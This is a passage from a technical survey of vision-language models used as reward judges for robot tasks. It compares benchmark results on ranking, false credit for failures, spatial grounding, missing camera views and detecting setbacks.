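C is the number of pairs the judge orders correctly, D is the number it orders incorrectly, and the denominator is the number of pairs among n attempts. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

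Suppose a robot has to put three cups on a tray. It places all three in rollout A, two in B, one in C and none in D. A judge scores the rollouts 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. Of the six pairs, only B and C are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the judge had swapped A and B instead, τ would also be 0.67, but the wrong rollout would be ranked first. If it had given A and B the same score and ordered the other pairs correctly, the tied pair would count as neither right nor wrong, and τ would be 5/6 = 0.83. Pairs of rollouts that are equally complete also count as neither under this formula, so even a perfect judge can score below 1.

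Liang and colleagues computed τ within each task and averaged over tasks. These are the results for 14 of the evaluators:

| Evaluator | Type | τ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 0.695 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | General-purpose | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose | 0.601 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | Fine-tuned | 0.572 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General-purpose | 0.559 |
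| Jev 1.14 | Fixed answers | 0.496 |
| Robometer-4B | Fine-tuned | 0.473 |
| GPT-6 Luna | General-purpose | 0.444 |
| RynnValue-4B | Fine-tuned | 0.419 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General-purpose | 0.332 |
| RoboReward-4B | Fine-tuned | 0.314 |
| GVL (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Zero-shot method | 0.271 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Zero-shot method | 0.081 |

If there were no ties, GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.695 would mean that it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly, and TOPReward's score of 0.081 would mean that it ordered 54% correctly. When the researchers used only one camera view of each attempt, the evaluators kept roughly the same order.

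General-purpose models took the first four places in ranking, whereas the best filters were mostly fine-tuned models. The contrast was most striking for RoboReward, which had a τ of 0.314, but 93% of the attempts in its top tenth were full successes. This is probably due in large part to its use of only five grades. Many attempts at a task receive the same grade, which lowers τ, but a high grade can still be a reliable sign of success.

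The order of frames in the query also matters here. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.601 with the frames in order and 0.271 with GVL's shuffled frames. Shuffling removes a shortcut but makes it harder to follow what happened, and for a final score that harm seems to outweigh the benefit.

Rescaling may have hurt TOPReward's result. The survey lists its output as rescaled within each attempt, which would remove most of the difference in score between a success and a failure. But Robometer's developers ranked attempts by TOPReward's raw scores on their own benchmark and found a τ of only 0.13, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

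### RoboRewardBench and RBM-EVAL

Two earlier benchmarks also test endpoint judgments. For RoboRewardBench, Lee and colleagues collected 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. Each video has a grade from 1 to 5 on the same scale as RoboReward's training data, and a person checked every grade against the video. None of the task descriptions appear in the training data. A model's score is the average distance between its grades and the correct ones, so lower is better.

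The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward had the lowest average error of the 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.691, then GPT-5 with 0.811, the smaller RoboReward with 0.845 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.851. The weakest model had an average error of 1.607. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.395 on one collection of videos and 1.394 on another.

The overall figure gives each collection of videos equal weight. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the videos, over a third, but the published averages imply that it counts for only about a twentieth of the result. Its failures are natural, while most failures elsewhere are clipped videos or counterfactual instructions, like those RoboReward trained on. Even without that advantage, the two RoboReward models had lower errors on RoboArena (0.768 and 0.806) than GPT-5 mini (0.862) and GPT-5 (1.028). They had trained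 on other RoboArena videos, though, so the robot was in their training data.

Grading error and ranking accuracy measure different things. A judge that graded every attempt one step too low would have an error of 1 but still rank them all correctly.

RBM-EVAL measures ranking directly. Liang and colleagues (a different Liang from the survey's), who developed Robometer, recorded the main part of RBM-EVAL, called RBM-EVAL-OOD, at three universities so that none of the tested models could have trained on it. They collected failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks and computed τ from the final scores. The paper's text gives the size as 976 attempts, but a table gives 571.

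Robometer had the highest τ, at 0.64. The smaller RoboReward reached 0.50 and the larger one 0.47, although the larger one was clearly better on RoboRewardBench. GVL with GPT-5 mini reached only 0.19. Training on preference comparisons between videos accounts for part of Robometer's lead. A version trained only to predict progress had a τ of 0.31, and adding the comparisons raised it to 0.54, while its value-order correlation hardly changed.

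The developers also tested direct comparisons of two attempts. When the attempts differed in quality, Robometer chose the better one in 82.5% of pairs, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5 mini. When the attempts showed different tasks, Robometer chose the one that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was given only the last frame of each attempt, so the gap reflects how it was queried as much as the model itself.

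When their developers published them, both benchmarks had a fine-tuned model in first place. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *D&A* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, now leads on both when it describes the video before scoring it.

The τ values from RBM-EVAL and RRM-Bench-1K are not directly comparable, because the robots, tasks and numbers of ties differ. Still, Robometer, the smaller RoboReward and TOPReward rank in that order on both. All three score lower on RRM-Bench-1K, which none of their developers built.

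The Robometer paper also tests whether filtering leads to better policies. The model retrieved the 100 segments it rated best for an instruction from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing many things, and these segments were used to fine-tune a general robot policy. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, the resulting policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on segments chosen by the best alternative method. The other methods also found segments of the right task, but more of those segments showed failed or clumsy attempts.

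### Why ranking tolerates errors that training does not

A ranking depends only on the order of the final scores, so a judge can miss an object being dropped halfway through a video and still rank the attempt correctly if it judges the final state correctly. RoboReward is among the best filters on RRM-Bench-1K even though it detects fewer losses of progress than any other specialised model. With a dense reward, the same mistake would mean that the policy receives no penalty for dropping the object.

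The other difference is that the attempts in a ranking already exist. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to one failure in every 100, perhaps because the arm hides the empty plate. A filter applied to 500 successes and 500 failures lets about five bad examples through. A policy trained on the score gets the same reward for hiding the plate as for filling it, and if hiding is easier, it can learn to hide the plate almost every time.

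Choosing the best of many attempts is not completely safe either, because it is also a search for high scores. If one attempt in 100 is a failure that outscores every real success, the chance of getting at least one such failure in five attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In 100 attempts, it is about 63%. A judge that works well for choosing among a handful of attempts may therefore need another test before a developer uses it on hundreds.

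## Objects, places and hidden evidence

A failed attempt can look like a success. A robot told to put the red bowl on the plate may pick up the blue bowl, or put the red one on a tray. It may make all the right movements with an empty gripper, or stop with the bowl held just above the plate. To score these attempts correctly, a judge needs grounding, which means matching the words of the instruction to the right object, place and relation in the image. It also needs a view that shows the outcome.

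### Failures that score like successes

Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from two RRM-Bench-1K suites, one covering motion without effect and the other covering wrong objects, destinations or order. They counted how often a failed attempt's final score matched or exceeded the median score of the full successes at the same task, and called this false credit.

| Evaluator | False credit |
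|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% |
| Robometer-4B | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Jev 1.14 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 50% |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 56% |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 56% |
| LRM-8B | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

About half of the successes score at or above the median for successes, so a judge with false credit of 50% or more barely separates these failures from successes. Apart from TOPReward, which uses an unmodified Qwen3-VL, all five evaluators in that range are models fine-tuned to score robots. A single attempt changes a result by 3 percentage points, so small differences in rank among the first six evaluators mean little, but the gap between those six and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

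Surprisingly, the better judges gave less false credit here than to attempts that achieved nothing, where the figures were 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 21% for Robometer. Both samples are small, and the researchers scored the motion failures only from cameras that showed the missing effect. The low figures therefore apply to judges that see a finished attempt, often from a good angle.

### Wrong objects and wrong destinations

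Judges do much worse when they have to notice a wrong placement as it happens. Under the benchmark's labels, a robot gets provisional credit while it carries out a step and loses that credit if the step fails. The task state therefore falls when the robot drops an object or releases one in the wrong place. In the videos, the task state falls 704 times after a drop or a failed release and 54 times after a placement at a wrong destination.

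A model that often reports falls will detect some of every kind by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared each model's detection rate for one kind of fall with how often it reported falls overall. Every general-purpose VLM detected drops and failed releases at a rate 10 to 36 percentage points above its overall reporting rate, but none exceeded that rate by more than 4 points for wrong placements. With Sequence queries, which show the whole video in order, the VLMs detected 12% to 39% of the drops and failed releases but only 0% to 6% of the wrong placements.

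A neat release into the wrong basket looks like progress unless the judge checks which basket the instruction named, whereas a dropped object looks like a setback under any instruction. In one video of a wrong-basket release, filmed from the robot's wrist, the scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept rising after the release, and Opus 5.5's score reached full completion. Several fine-tuned models lowered their scores at the release and then raised them again. Only VLAC-Cut's score ended near zero, although that model gave false credit to half of the failures in the table.

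A judge whose score doesn't fall after a wrong placement hasn't always given false credit, because it may have given no credit for carrying the object. But the same is true of drops, so this doesn't explain why the VLMs detect drops and not wrong placements. Fine-tuned models responded to wrong placements somewhat more often. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model detected them at rates 19 points above their overall rates, but no fine-tuned model detected more than half of them.

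The general-purpose VLMs do use the instruction to some extent. Some videos in the benchmark come with both the full task and a narrower one, such as handling a single object. Liang and colleagues looked at 322 cases in which the robot had completed only the narrower task, and compared the scores for the same moment under the two instructions. With Sequence queries, the general-purpose VLMs scored the narrower task higher in 68% to 90% of cases. The four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%, and VLAC-Cut in 39%. These fine-tuned models seem to depend more on what the robot is doing than on what the instruction asks for.

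The benchmark doesn't report a separate rate for wrong objects, because its constraint suite groups them with wrong destinations, omitted objects and steps done in the wrong order. Wrong-object failures matter for training because another test, CriticHack, showed that optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward can increase them along with successes.

Datasets also differ in how much credit they give such a failure. In the wrong-basket video, the RRM-Bench-1K label returns to zero, but the instructions that Lee and colleagues wrote for checking RoboReward's training labels allow a grade of 3 out of 5 when the robot handles the wrong object or gets the main spatial relation wrong. A model trained on those labels may have learned to give partial credit for a wrong placement, and a developer who wants such attempts to score zero would have to change the labels. Lee and colleagues also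 define "left" from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view, so the correct destination can depend on the camera's position.

### Motion without its effect

A robot can wipe a table without removing the stain. In one RRM-Bench-1K video, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video. After the failed watering, the scores from six evaluators, including Claude Opus 5.5, stayed the same or rose, while those from GPT-6 Luna, SOLE-R1 and a Robo-Dopamine model fell.

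The same tendency appears across the benchmark. In 922 one-second steps, the robot completed an action that did not advance the task state. With Pair queries, which show two images and ask whether the second is closer to the goal, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 reported progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often in these steps than in steps where nothing relevant happened. Evidently, these models are more likely to report progress when an action is completed, even if it has no effect. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 showed no such increase, but this is not reassuring, because they reported progress very often in general, even in 51% to 72% of the steps where the task state fell.

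Lee and colleagues document three similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google DeepMind model built to reason about robots and estimate their progress. They also asked the model to describe each video in great detail, in a separate request that did not mention the task.

- A robot had to pull out a drawer. It failed to grasp the handle, and the drawer stayed shut. The model graded the attempt 5 out of 5. In its description, the gripper closed around the handle and the arm pulled back, "dragging the wooden box with it".
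- In another attempt at the same task, the robot opened the drawer, and the model gave it 2 out of 5. The description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp it".
- A robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. In the last frame, the monkey was still hanging above the towel. The model graded the attempt 5 out of 5 and described the gripper "placing the toy onto the cloth".

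All three descriptions get the scene right, and the two drawer descriptions even mention the label on a can of green beans in the background. The errors concern the event that decides the grade. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story of grasping and pulling from partial evidence. This is more plausible because the descriptions were requested separately, without an instruction that could suggest the drawer should move. But for the same reason, they don't show how the model arrived at its grades. In the second case, it's also unclear whether the model overlooked the drawer opening or never received the frames that showed it.

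The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often the model fails in these ways. Its average error across RoboRewardBench was 0.906 grades, which placed it 11th of 22 models.

### Contact and distance

The error about the hovering monkey also involves depth. In a flat image, a toy above a towel and a toy on the towel can cover nearly the same pixels, so the judge has to tell them apart by shadows, size and position.

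*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether frontier models recover such a layout or rely on the flat picture. It uses computer-generated scenes with four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. Models answer true or false to statements that one object is closer or taller than another, that two objects touch, that one stands between two others, or that one would fit through a gap.

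For each relation, Dan defined a cue that someone judging from the flat picture might use. In one scene, the models had to judge whether a cube fits between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, so the cube looks too big. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits. The proportions differ because the cube appears at about 118 pixels per unit and the gap, which is farther away and seen at a slant, at only about 32. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube does not fit. When they received a map of the scene from above, all three answered that it does.

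Dan balanced the statements so that the cue gives the right answer exactly half of the time, and measured reliance on it with a shortcut gap:

gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the first kind of question correctly and 61% of the second, a gap of 35 percentage points. Across all difficulty levels, the three models were right 76% to 86% of the time, with gaps of 18 to 37 points. These results are from low reasoning effort; high effort narrowed the gap on the fitting questions for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not close it.

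Part of the gap has other causes. In every question about touching that has a misleading cue, a third object partly hides the scene, so the model may fail because of that object rather than the cue. Without the questions about touching and standing between, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. The models were also 10 to 22 points less accurate on real photographs in which the lower of two objects was the farther one, so the effect is not limited to artificial scenes.

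The test is too easy in one way for a model that judges a robot's work, because it includes only objects that touch or are separated by more than half the smallest dimension of either object. A model could answer every question about touching correctly and still miss that a bowl is hovering slightly above a plate.

### Views that do not show the outcome

Sometimes the evidence a model needs is missing from the image. In one RRM-Bench-1K video, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same successful attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view.

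Giving a low score is cautious, but a real failure would get the same score. A developer who filters data by this score loses one good example, and training a policy on it would penalise the policy for a success.

Liang and colleagues paired each of 347 videos that had partial or insufficient evidence with a better view of the same attempt. They tested how well each evaluator identified rises and falls in the task state, which were the same in both views. Of the 26 evaluators, 24 scored lower with the worse view. On the measure that weights rises and falls equally, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 0.618 to 0.557, GPT-6.1 Sol from 0.559 to 0.491, and GPT-6 Luna from 0.466 to 0.337. Extra cameras help some models recover the missing evidence.

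In 22 further videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, so the right response is to report that the view is insufficient. With Pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps in these videos, and Jev 1.14 did so in 96%. With Sequence queries, the VLMs returned almost constant scores, which rose in at most 7.2% of the steps.

The Pair result comes partly from the prompt, which requires the model to answer +1 or −1 and to choose the better-supported direction if the evidence is ambiguous. None of the 27 evaluators, as tested, could report that evidence was missing.

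Ordinary accuracy figures hide this problem. The task state rose in 182 of the 194 steps scored in these videos, so a judge that answers "progress" without looking scores 94%, while one that correctly leaves its score unchanged is marked wrong on all 182. Liang and colleagues conclude that such views need a separate test in which abstaining or leaving the score unchanged counts as correct.

Allowing free text would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models could answer freely, but they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Claude models expressed some doubt in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a developer can't treat hedging as a reliable sign that an answer is wrong.

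### Perception or reasoning

Better vision would help a judge that accepts the wrong basket only if it misread the image. The judge may instead have seen both baskets clearly and failed to compare them with the instruction.

An early benchmark, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), tested whether 16 VLMs could pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. The best models of the time struggled with the 1,250 pairs, and GPT-4o chose correctly in about 65% of them. Errors were most common when the choice depended on whether an object was present or on recognising something in the image. Error rates on those pairs were above 67%, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning questions.

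This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers kept only the perception pairs that four small models all misjudged, but did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. On pairs drawn at random, Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time. The figures show that VLM judges had serious perceptual blind spots in 2024, but they do not show that perception was generally harder for them than reasoning.

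Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge the same pair several times and took a majority vote. With seven votes, GPT-4o's average accuracy across the three kinds of task, weighted equally, rose from 60.3% to 62.7%. With five votes, two large open models got worse by 1.7 and 2.6 points. These results would be expected if many errors recur when a model judges the same pair again. A majority of five independent votes is right 84% of the time if the model judges the pair correctly 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if it judges the pair correctly 40% of the time.

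*Humanity's First Exam* provides much more recent evidence, from November 2026. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Most of these were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped by another. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one. If a robot has to put three cups on a tray, a miscount of one is enough for a reward model to judge a failure as a success.

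A language model assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked them. However, a second model attributed nearly the same share of errors to perception (72%) and agreed on the specific cause in 84% of cases.

The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that perception is the limit. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on four tries each. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 85% of the time. Averaged over 18 models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the pass rate by 29.7 percentage points on logical deduction, 13.1 points on spatial relations and only 1.9 points on counting objects in images. Reasoning can help with spatial relations because a model can infer "closer" from "in front of", but it can't help a model count an object it hasn't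 seen.

Using a second model as a check may help less than expected, because different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused hardly any errors. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions, so a human reviewer is likely to catch different mistakes.

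Dan's experiment separates the two causes most directly. The three frontier models were right 99% to 100% of the time when they received the objects' floor coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of the picture. They could reason about the layout almost perfectly but had trouble recovering it from the image.

Even then, "perception" covers more than the vision encoder. Dan found that, in two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear function could recover the objects' floor positions from the language model's internal state about as well as from exact pixel measurements. But when these models had to draw a map of the scene, they flattened its depth to between a quarter and a third of the correct proportion. Some of the necessary information had reached the language model but was missing from its answer. RoboReward and Robometer are both built on Qwen3-VL, so fine-tuning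 may help them make better use of information the model already has.

For contact, distance and counting, the VLMs' main weakness is in describing the scene accurately from the image. It is less clear why they misjudge objects placed at the wrong destination. They may be confusing the baskets or treating any tidy placement as progress, and RRM-Bench-1K was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

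### Improvement in newer models

Models are quickly becoming more reliable on visual questions. This table shows how often several models passed Kelly and colleagues' strict test, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. The visual questions cover counting, colours, arrows, charts and text in images. The spatial questions cover relations such as "behind" and "inside" and keeping track of positions, and some of them have no image.

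| Model | Reasoning effort | Visual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Highest tested | 30.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest tested | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Highest tested | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Highest tested | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest tested | 90.2% | 90.1% |

Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions before any of these models came out, so they could not have written them to defeat these models. The tested models' answers did, however, influence which questions they kept. Claude Fable roughly doubled its results from one version to the next, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about as reliable on visual questions as on questions of reasoning and language, where it passed 88.9%.

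Liang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort for RRM-Bench-1K, and the table suggests that more effort or a newer model would make perception more reliable. But each question in *Humanity's First Exam* covers one thing and states what to look for. A robot judge has to check the destination without being told to, and seeing the basket more accurately helps only if it does.

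## Progress, reversals and elapsed time

A dense reward has to fall when the robot undoes its work, for example by dropping a bowl it had already placed. The training data for reward models contains few examples of this. Most of the data shows robots succeeding, and in a successful recording a later frame nearly always shows a task closer to done.

### Progress labels taken from the clock

The easiest way to label progress in a successful demonstration is to use the fraction of its time that has elapsed, because nobody has to watch the video. Robometer and many other fine-tuned models were trained partly on such labels.

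Suppose a demonstration shows a robot putting three books on a shelf. A model could predict the time-based labels by counting the shelved books or by estimating elapsed time, perhaps from the number of frames so far or from how far the arm has got through its routine. Estimating time fits the labels better, because they keep rising between placements while the number of shelved books stays the same. The two methods give clearly different scores only when time passes without progress or the robot undoes earlier progress. Liang and colleagues point out that time-based labels do not mark such cases.

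Some developers use the time remaining instead of progress. The model in *RynnValue* (2026) learns from temporal distance and predicts the seconds left until completion, so a slow robot gets a worse score than a fast one at the same point in the task. Its developers tried to prevent shortcuts by sampling frames at random times and shuffling their order.

Another option is to label the stages of a task. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) used a simple grid game in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. They divided the game into 20 ordered stages, with two example images for each. Their reward compares the current image with the examples and is higher for later stages, so an agent that wanders back to the start loses reward however much time has passed. Policies trained on this reward reached near-perfect success within a million steps, whereas CLIP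 similarity to the final goal alone did not produce a useful policy. The same approach failed to train a simulated humanoid to stand up, partly because irrelevant poses looked like real stages.

### What value-order correlation rewards

Value-order correlation (VOC), the usual measure of a progress score, has the same weakness as the time-based label. Suppose the robot shelves its three books and then knocks the shelf over. One score follows the clock and another follows the task state:

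| | Start | One book | Two books | Three books | Shelf falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock-following score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| State-following score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

The clock-following score rises at every step, so its VOC is 1, even though it reaches its maximum while the shelf is lying on the floor. The state-following score is correct at every step, but its VOC is 0.21.

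Researchers usually compute VOC only on successful attempts, which would exclude this one. But if the recording had stopped before the shelf fell, both scores would have had a VOC of 1. On smooth successes, VOC can't distinguish a model that tracks task progress from one that tracks only elapsed time.

The developers of VLM rewards have acknowledged some of these limits. Ma and colleagues, who introduced VOC, wrote that it best suits tasks whose frames have a single correct order in an expert demonstration. Chen and colleagues added that a score that does not depend on the instruction could still correlate strongly with progress on successful demonstrations.

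Liang and colleagues measured the problem with a control whose scores depend only on elapsed time. Its VOC on RRM-Bench-1K was 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator. It detected no falls in the task state, and its rank agreement (τ) was zero because it gives every attempt the same final score. They calculated VOC from the scores rather than their ranks, which makes little difference in the book example (0.24 instead of 0.21).

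General tests of whether VLMs understand time often ask about order too. OpenGVL, for instance, gives models shuffled frames from 200 robot videos, and open models do far worse on it than proprietary ones. Some of that gap seems to come from how the models have to answer. On 33 collections of robot demonstrations, Chen and colleagues measured a VOC of 0.218 when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote percentages for shuffled frames, and 0.874 when they read the probability of "True" from the same model. A model that does poorly on an ordering test may therefore still be able to follow events. Good results also don't prove that a model notices when events go wrong.

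### Precision and recall on falls

A direct test is to ask whether the task moved forward or backward between two moments. People may disagree on whether a half-folded towel is 40% or 50% done, but they will probably agree that unfolding it is a setback. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied this idea in RoboPulse, a set of 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks, with about as many setbacks as advances. Its successor, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), introduced RoboPulse++, which uses intervals sampled from robot attempts.

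Liang and colleagues adapted the RoboPulse++ test but kept the natural proportions of rises and falls. They scored every one-second step in which the task state changed. There were 17,381 such steps, and the state fell in 1,702 of them, or 9.8%. Three measures describe how well a model detects these falls:

precision = real falls reported / all falls reported

recall = real falls reported / all real falls

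F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed falls. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. These are the results for 11 evaluators and the elapsed-time control, in order of VOC. The general-purpose models answered Sequence queries, which show the whole video in order.

| Evaluator | VOC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
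|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.135 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| GVL (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.788 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
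| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.153 | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.379 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.324 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.202 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 of any evaluator using a single camera view, at 0.366, but it missed three quarters of the falls.

RoboReward shows the problem with VOC most clearly. Its VOC was high, at 0.807, but it detected only 4% of the falls, and its F1 was 0.072. Its five grades are so coarse that its output didn't change in 73% of the steps. A few upward jumps during a successful video are enough for a high VOC. Across the fine-tuned and specialised models, VOC and F1 on falls were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.38. In 52 of the 153 pairs of these models, the one with the higher VOC had the lower F1.

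For comparison, a program that answered "falling" at every step would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. TOPReward barely beats it, and PRIMO-R1 and RoboReward do worse. Most of the specialised models report falls far too often. The median one reported a fall in 25% of the steps where the task state rose.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because a program that always answers "rising" is right in 90.2% of the steps, while no evaluator was right in more than 86.5%. Liang and colleagues therefore also report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. Always answering "rising" gives an F1 of 0.95 on rises and 0 on falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised models that worked from a single view scored below that. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones.

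### False alarms and missed falls

The choice between Pair and Sequence queries trades missed falls against false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol's precision and recall imply roughly these totals:

| Query style | Falls caught | Falls missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 415 | 1,290 | 150 |
| Pair | 600 | 1,100 | 1,250 |

Switching to Pair queries catches about 190 more falls but raises about 1,100 more false alarms. That might suit a monitor if a person checks each alarm, but in training, each false alarm penalises the robot for making progress. The overall F1 is similar for both styles (0.366 and 0.340), so it doesn't help a developer choose between them.

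Jev 1.14 was the exception to this trade-off. Both its precision and its recall were higher with Sequence queries.

Models would raise more false alarms in practice than in this test, because the test leaves out steps in which the task state didn't change. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for reporting a setback while the robot is standing still.

### Which falls the models notice

About half of the falls in the benchmark (863) come at the end of a failed attempt at one part of the task, when the robot loses only its provisional credit. A judge that gave no credit for reaching towards a book has none to take away when the robot misses it, but the test counts this as a missed fall. Some of the low recall therefore reflects the labelling convention rather than an inability to detect failure.

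Falls in which the robot loses something it had already achieved don't have this problem. All seven VLMs, under both query styles, and 15 of the 18 single-view specialised models detected these losses more often than they reported falls in general. Robometer caught 55% of them and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model 68%, but RoboReward caught none. Of the specialised models in the table, VLAC-Cut had the best F1 on falls but caught only 15% of these losses. The benchmark has only 66 of these falls, from seven attempts, so the percentages could be quite different on other videos.

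In one of the seven, a real version of the book example, the robot sweeps the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators. Five dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell. Flora-Rewarder stayed near 0.5, and PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident. All three have a much higher VOC than Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B, whose score did drop.

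A score can also fall at the wrong times. In another video, a robot fails three times to put flowers in a vase but leaves two in place by the end, which is half of the task. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose each time the robot carried a flower and fell back when the carrying stopped, whether or not the flower stayed in the vase, so it ended near zero. The scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut instead kept rising through every failure. Both Robo-Dopamine models in the comparison lowered their scores at each failure and ended close to the correct value.

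Liang and colleagues checked how often scores follow elapsed time in 131 attempts where the task state fell at some point or never reached completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. This happened in 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any evaluator, so the scores tend to track elapsed time slightly more closely than the task state but do not simply reproduce it.

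### What sparse frames hide

Many judges receive only a small sample of a video's frames. In the benchmark, Robometer and RynnValue each received eight evenly spaced frames per video. That is a frame every two seconds for a typical 15-second video, but only one about every 16 seconds for the longest videos, which last almost two minutes. If a robot drops a book and puts it back within such a gap, the frames on either side look the same and give the model no evidence that anything happened.

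Sparse frames also make it harder to tell when a setback happened. To get a score for every second, the researchers drew straight lines between the scores these models gave. If one frame scores 0.6 and the next, 16 seconds later, scores 0.2, the line falls gradually for all 16 seconds, although the book may have dropped within one second. If the robot made progress during the other seconds, the falling line counts as a false alarm for those seconds.

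More frames alone are not enough, though. The general-purpose VLMs saw one frame per second and still missed most falls with Sequence queries. Frames can also be too close together. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduced its robot videos from 30 frames per second to five because neighbouring frames differed so little that noise could affect the score.

The weakness may also come from what VLMs learn before they are fine-tuned for robotics. In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs lack a good model of how scenes change because they train mainly on still images and widely spaced frames. They instead built their progress model on a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop. It achieved the best VOC on standard benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because a model that only tracks elapsed time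 would get a perfect score. It also came first on their own set of 800 imperfect attempts with human labels for individual frames, which is stronger evidence. The RRM-Bench-1K evaluation didn't include the model, so how well it would detect falls in progress there is unknown.

### Rewound videos and real retries

Like Robometer, the World Value Model uses rewound videos as artificial setbacks. Its training segments play normally, repeat frames or run in reverse. The repeated frames show the model that time can pass without progress.

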